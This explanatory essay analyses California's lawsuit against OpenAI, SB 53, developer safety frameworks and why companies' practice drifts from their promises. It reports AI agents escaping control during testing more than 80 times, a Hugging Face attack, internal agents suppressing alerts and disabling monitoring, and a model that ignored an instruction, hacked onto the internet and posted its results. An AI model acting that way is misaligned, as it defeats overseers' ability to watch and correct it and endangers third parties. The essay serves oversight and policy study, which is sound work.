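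In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a separate case in the same court, four organisations bring such a claim against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. Much of the complaint's introduction consists of the companies' own warnings, including one in Anthropic's share registration filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Lawyers at these companies may conclude that candour about risk increases their legal exposure, although a company that sells shares has to disclose major risks anyway.

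### Why California didn't lead with its AI law

California has a law written for frontier AI developers, SB 53, but the caption of its complaint against OpenAI cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention SB 53, and neither do the Associated Press and International Business Times UK reports on the suit. This doesn't mean the state thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state might still raise a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice.

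California doesn't appear to have explained why it chose these two claims, but they fit better than SB 53. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a commitment in its framework or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. If the commitment can be read two ways, as in the Codex dispute, the state might lose on the wording. Under the Unfair Competition Law, it can challenge misleading statements about testing whether or not they concern a catastrophic risk. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, so it doesn't depend on what OpenAI had promised. California argues that unsafe testing could harm a considerable number of people and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value.

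The older laws also offer different remedies. California seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Finally, it wants a court order to change how the company works, which would probably matter most for a company of OpenAI's size.

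General laws also have a weakness, since they rarely specify in advance what a developer must do. Reading the nuisance section in June, for example, would not have taught OpenAI how to isolate a test environment. The state usually relies on such laws after something has gone wrong, and a case can last for years.

### What the number 80 means

OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This figure has attracted the most attention, but International Business Times UK points out that nobody has independently confirmed 80 cyberattacks. The cases could range in severity from an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have to one breaking into a hospital.

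The number would be worrying if OpenAI had run 1,000 tests and much less so if it had run ten million. Readers also can't tell from it whether OpenAI's safety got better or worse, because the count depends on how hard the company looked. Suppose a developer's agents escape 200 times in one year, and it notices and reports 20 of those escapes. The next year it improves both its test environments and its monitoring. Its agents escape only 100 times, but it notices and reports 80 of those escapes, four times as many as the year before.

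A regulator that punished the second report more severely than the first would discourage developers from looking for incidents. It could avoid this by asking how many tests the developer ran, how it defines a loss of control, how severe each case was and how many cases it estimates its monitoring misses. A developer could make that estimate by staging a few harmless escapes and counting how many its staff catch. California says it asked OpenAI for detailed information on all the incidents and received public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

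### When the rule and the risk move separately

Larkfield could return to compliance without becoming any safer. Suppose it promises to monitor every training run in which a model uses tools, and at first it monitors all 50 such runs a month. A year later it has 400 a month and monitors 120, breaking its promise on the other 280. It then changes "every training run" to "the highest-risk training runs", calls this a risk-based approach and publishes the new text within 30 days. Larkfield now complies, although 280 runs a month are still unmonitored. The following month it could stop monitoring another 60 without changing the text again, provided it considered them lower-risk.

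The new rule may be sensible if most of those runs are harmless. An outsider can't tell from the framework whether they are, but an auditor could check Larkfield's practice against both last year's text and this year's. Larkfield fails to meet the old text on 70% of its runs. Zhu warns that an auditor who works only from the current version will accept every unannounced change as part of the baseline. The audits Illinois will require from 2028 carry this risk because they check whether a company follows its plan, not whether the plan is good.

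A developer can do the same by reading its framework narrowly, which leaves even less trace. OpenAI's note on "in conjunction with" set out what the company took its framework to require, but the framework's text stayed the same. Zhu's study of revisions leaves out system cards, so it would not count the note as a change. Someone who read only the framework might interpret it as Calvin did. A developer could avoid this by publishing each interpretation next to the clause it concerns, with a date and the release that prompted it.

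Other duties apply when a developer releases a model, but the model can cause harm before then. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face attack to a new aeroplane crashing during a test flight onto people who never bought a ticket. California sets no minimum standard for the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send it. According to Transformer, a single science adviser reviews them. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, said outsiders have no way to know what companies put in them. A developer could therefore file on time every quarter while its test environments became steadily less able to contain the models inside them.

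A promise to monitor can also lose its value without anyone changing the monitoring. According to the Associated Press, the lawsuit cites an October report from OpenAI that agents deployed inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A developer that promises in its framework to "monitor internal use" might still comply even if its agents can switch the monitor off. A promise about results, such as catching at least 90% of planted escapes, would be harder to meet with such a monitor.

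A developer's statements can be accurate and still leave out what matters. In May 2026 OpenAI publicised an internal model's success in mathematics. In July it disclosed that the same model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Transformer calculated that the disclosure came at least ten weeks after the incident, which would put the incident before the mathematics announcement. The announcement could therefore have given readers the wrong impression of the model even if everything in it was true. It isn't clear when OpenAI's publicity staff learned of the incident.

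### Breaches that hardly matter

Larkfield can also break a rule without making anyone less safe. If it publishes a revised framework and its justification on day 31 instead of day 30, it has violated SB 53 and could in theory owe up to $1 million, but the delay has not made any model more dangerous. Or suppose its framework promises that biologists from a particular laboratory will run its expert trial. If that laboratory closes and Larkfield hires a better one, it has departed from its framework but probably improved the trial.

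These breaches are some evidence, since a company that often misses deadlines may be careless about other things. But a count of violations would make Larkfield look worse if it filed twelve forms late than if it rewrote its monitoring rule and filed everything on time. California's penalties depend on severity, so a court can treat the late forms leniently, but the penalty section doesn't let it penalise the rewritten rule.

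It would be better for a regulator or auditor to record, for each change, whether the developer followed the rule in force and, separately, what happened to the measured risk. The risk entry will often be "unknown", especially for internal use, and many unknowns would be a reason to ask for more testing.

### Did nobody know, or did nobody act?

Zhu considered two explanations for why a company's practice falls short of its promises. The first is that nobody inside the company could see the whole gap, which Diane Vaughan called structural secrecy in her work on Challenger. For example, the person who wrote the rule on monitoring may work in policy, while the person who disconnected a monitor works in infrastructure and has never read the rule. The second is what John Meyer and Brian Rowan called decoupling, where the company keeps formal procedures to show outsiders while its staff work independently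 of them.

The remedy depends on the explanation. If nobody can see the gap, OpenAI needs better logs and an office that reads all of them. But if people see it and carry on, better logs will only document the problem, and OpenAI needs someone outside the company with the power to object.

| Evidence | If structural secrecy is the cause | If decoupling is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Internal messages | Each team knew a part and nobody had put the parts together | People responsible for the public account knew that practice differed |
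| What the public account omits | Good and bad news alike | Mostly bad news |
| What happens when a senior manager learns of the gap | Someone soon changes the practice or the rule | The gap persists and so does the public account |
| Effect of better logs | The gap shrinks | The gap stays about the same |

Some of what is known about OpenAI fits structural secrecy. In August, a group of states wrote to the company about the breach. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) cites press reports, based on people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that the company often ran several evaluations at once and that these produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up. Signs of an escape could easily go unread in those conditions. The letter also cites reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. That could fit either explanation, depending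 on who knew and what they did next.

OpenAI's handling of the mathematics model also counts somewhat against decoupling. After the model posted its results, the company withdrew it from internal use, logged its misbehaviour and redeployed it only after improving the safeguards. It did this before the public knew about the incident, so it can't have been acting only for appearances. The expansion of monitoring after the Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence, because any company would tighten its controls under public scrutiny.

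The Codex dispute is harder to explain by structural secrecy, because someone at OpenAI knew about the problem: the company's own system card said its internal monitoring fell short of what a Safeguards Report would need. The difference between the written rule and the practice looks like decoupling, but an organisation trying to keep up appearances is unlikely to have published it. The dispute may just be a disagreement about what a badly drafted sentence meant.

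Zhu similarly uses two explanations for how developers disclose framework revisions. Many changes are only partially announced, which Zhu attributes to structural secrecy, because the people who write a changelog think in themes and don't notice every commitment that changed. Developers also say little about the commitments they weaken, which Zhu attributes to decoupling. But Zhu's collection contains only two labelled versions of OpenAI's framework, and one revision is far too little to show a habit at that company.

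Both explanations could be true of the same company. Engineers might miss an escape because they have too much to read, while managers who know the engineers are overloaded keep describing the oversight as constant. California's phrase "ignored or missed" leaves this question open. Answering it would require the alerts from the weeks before the attack, a record of who opened them, and drafts of OpenAI's public statements about its testing from the same period. The state could obtain these if the lawsuit reaches discovery, though an earlier settlement might keep them private.
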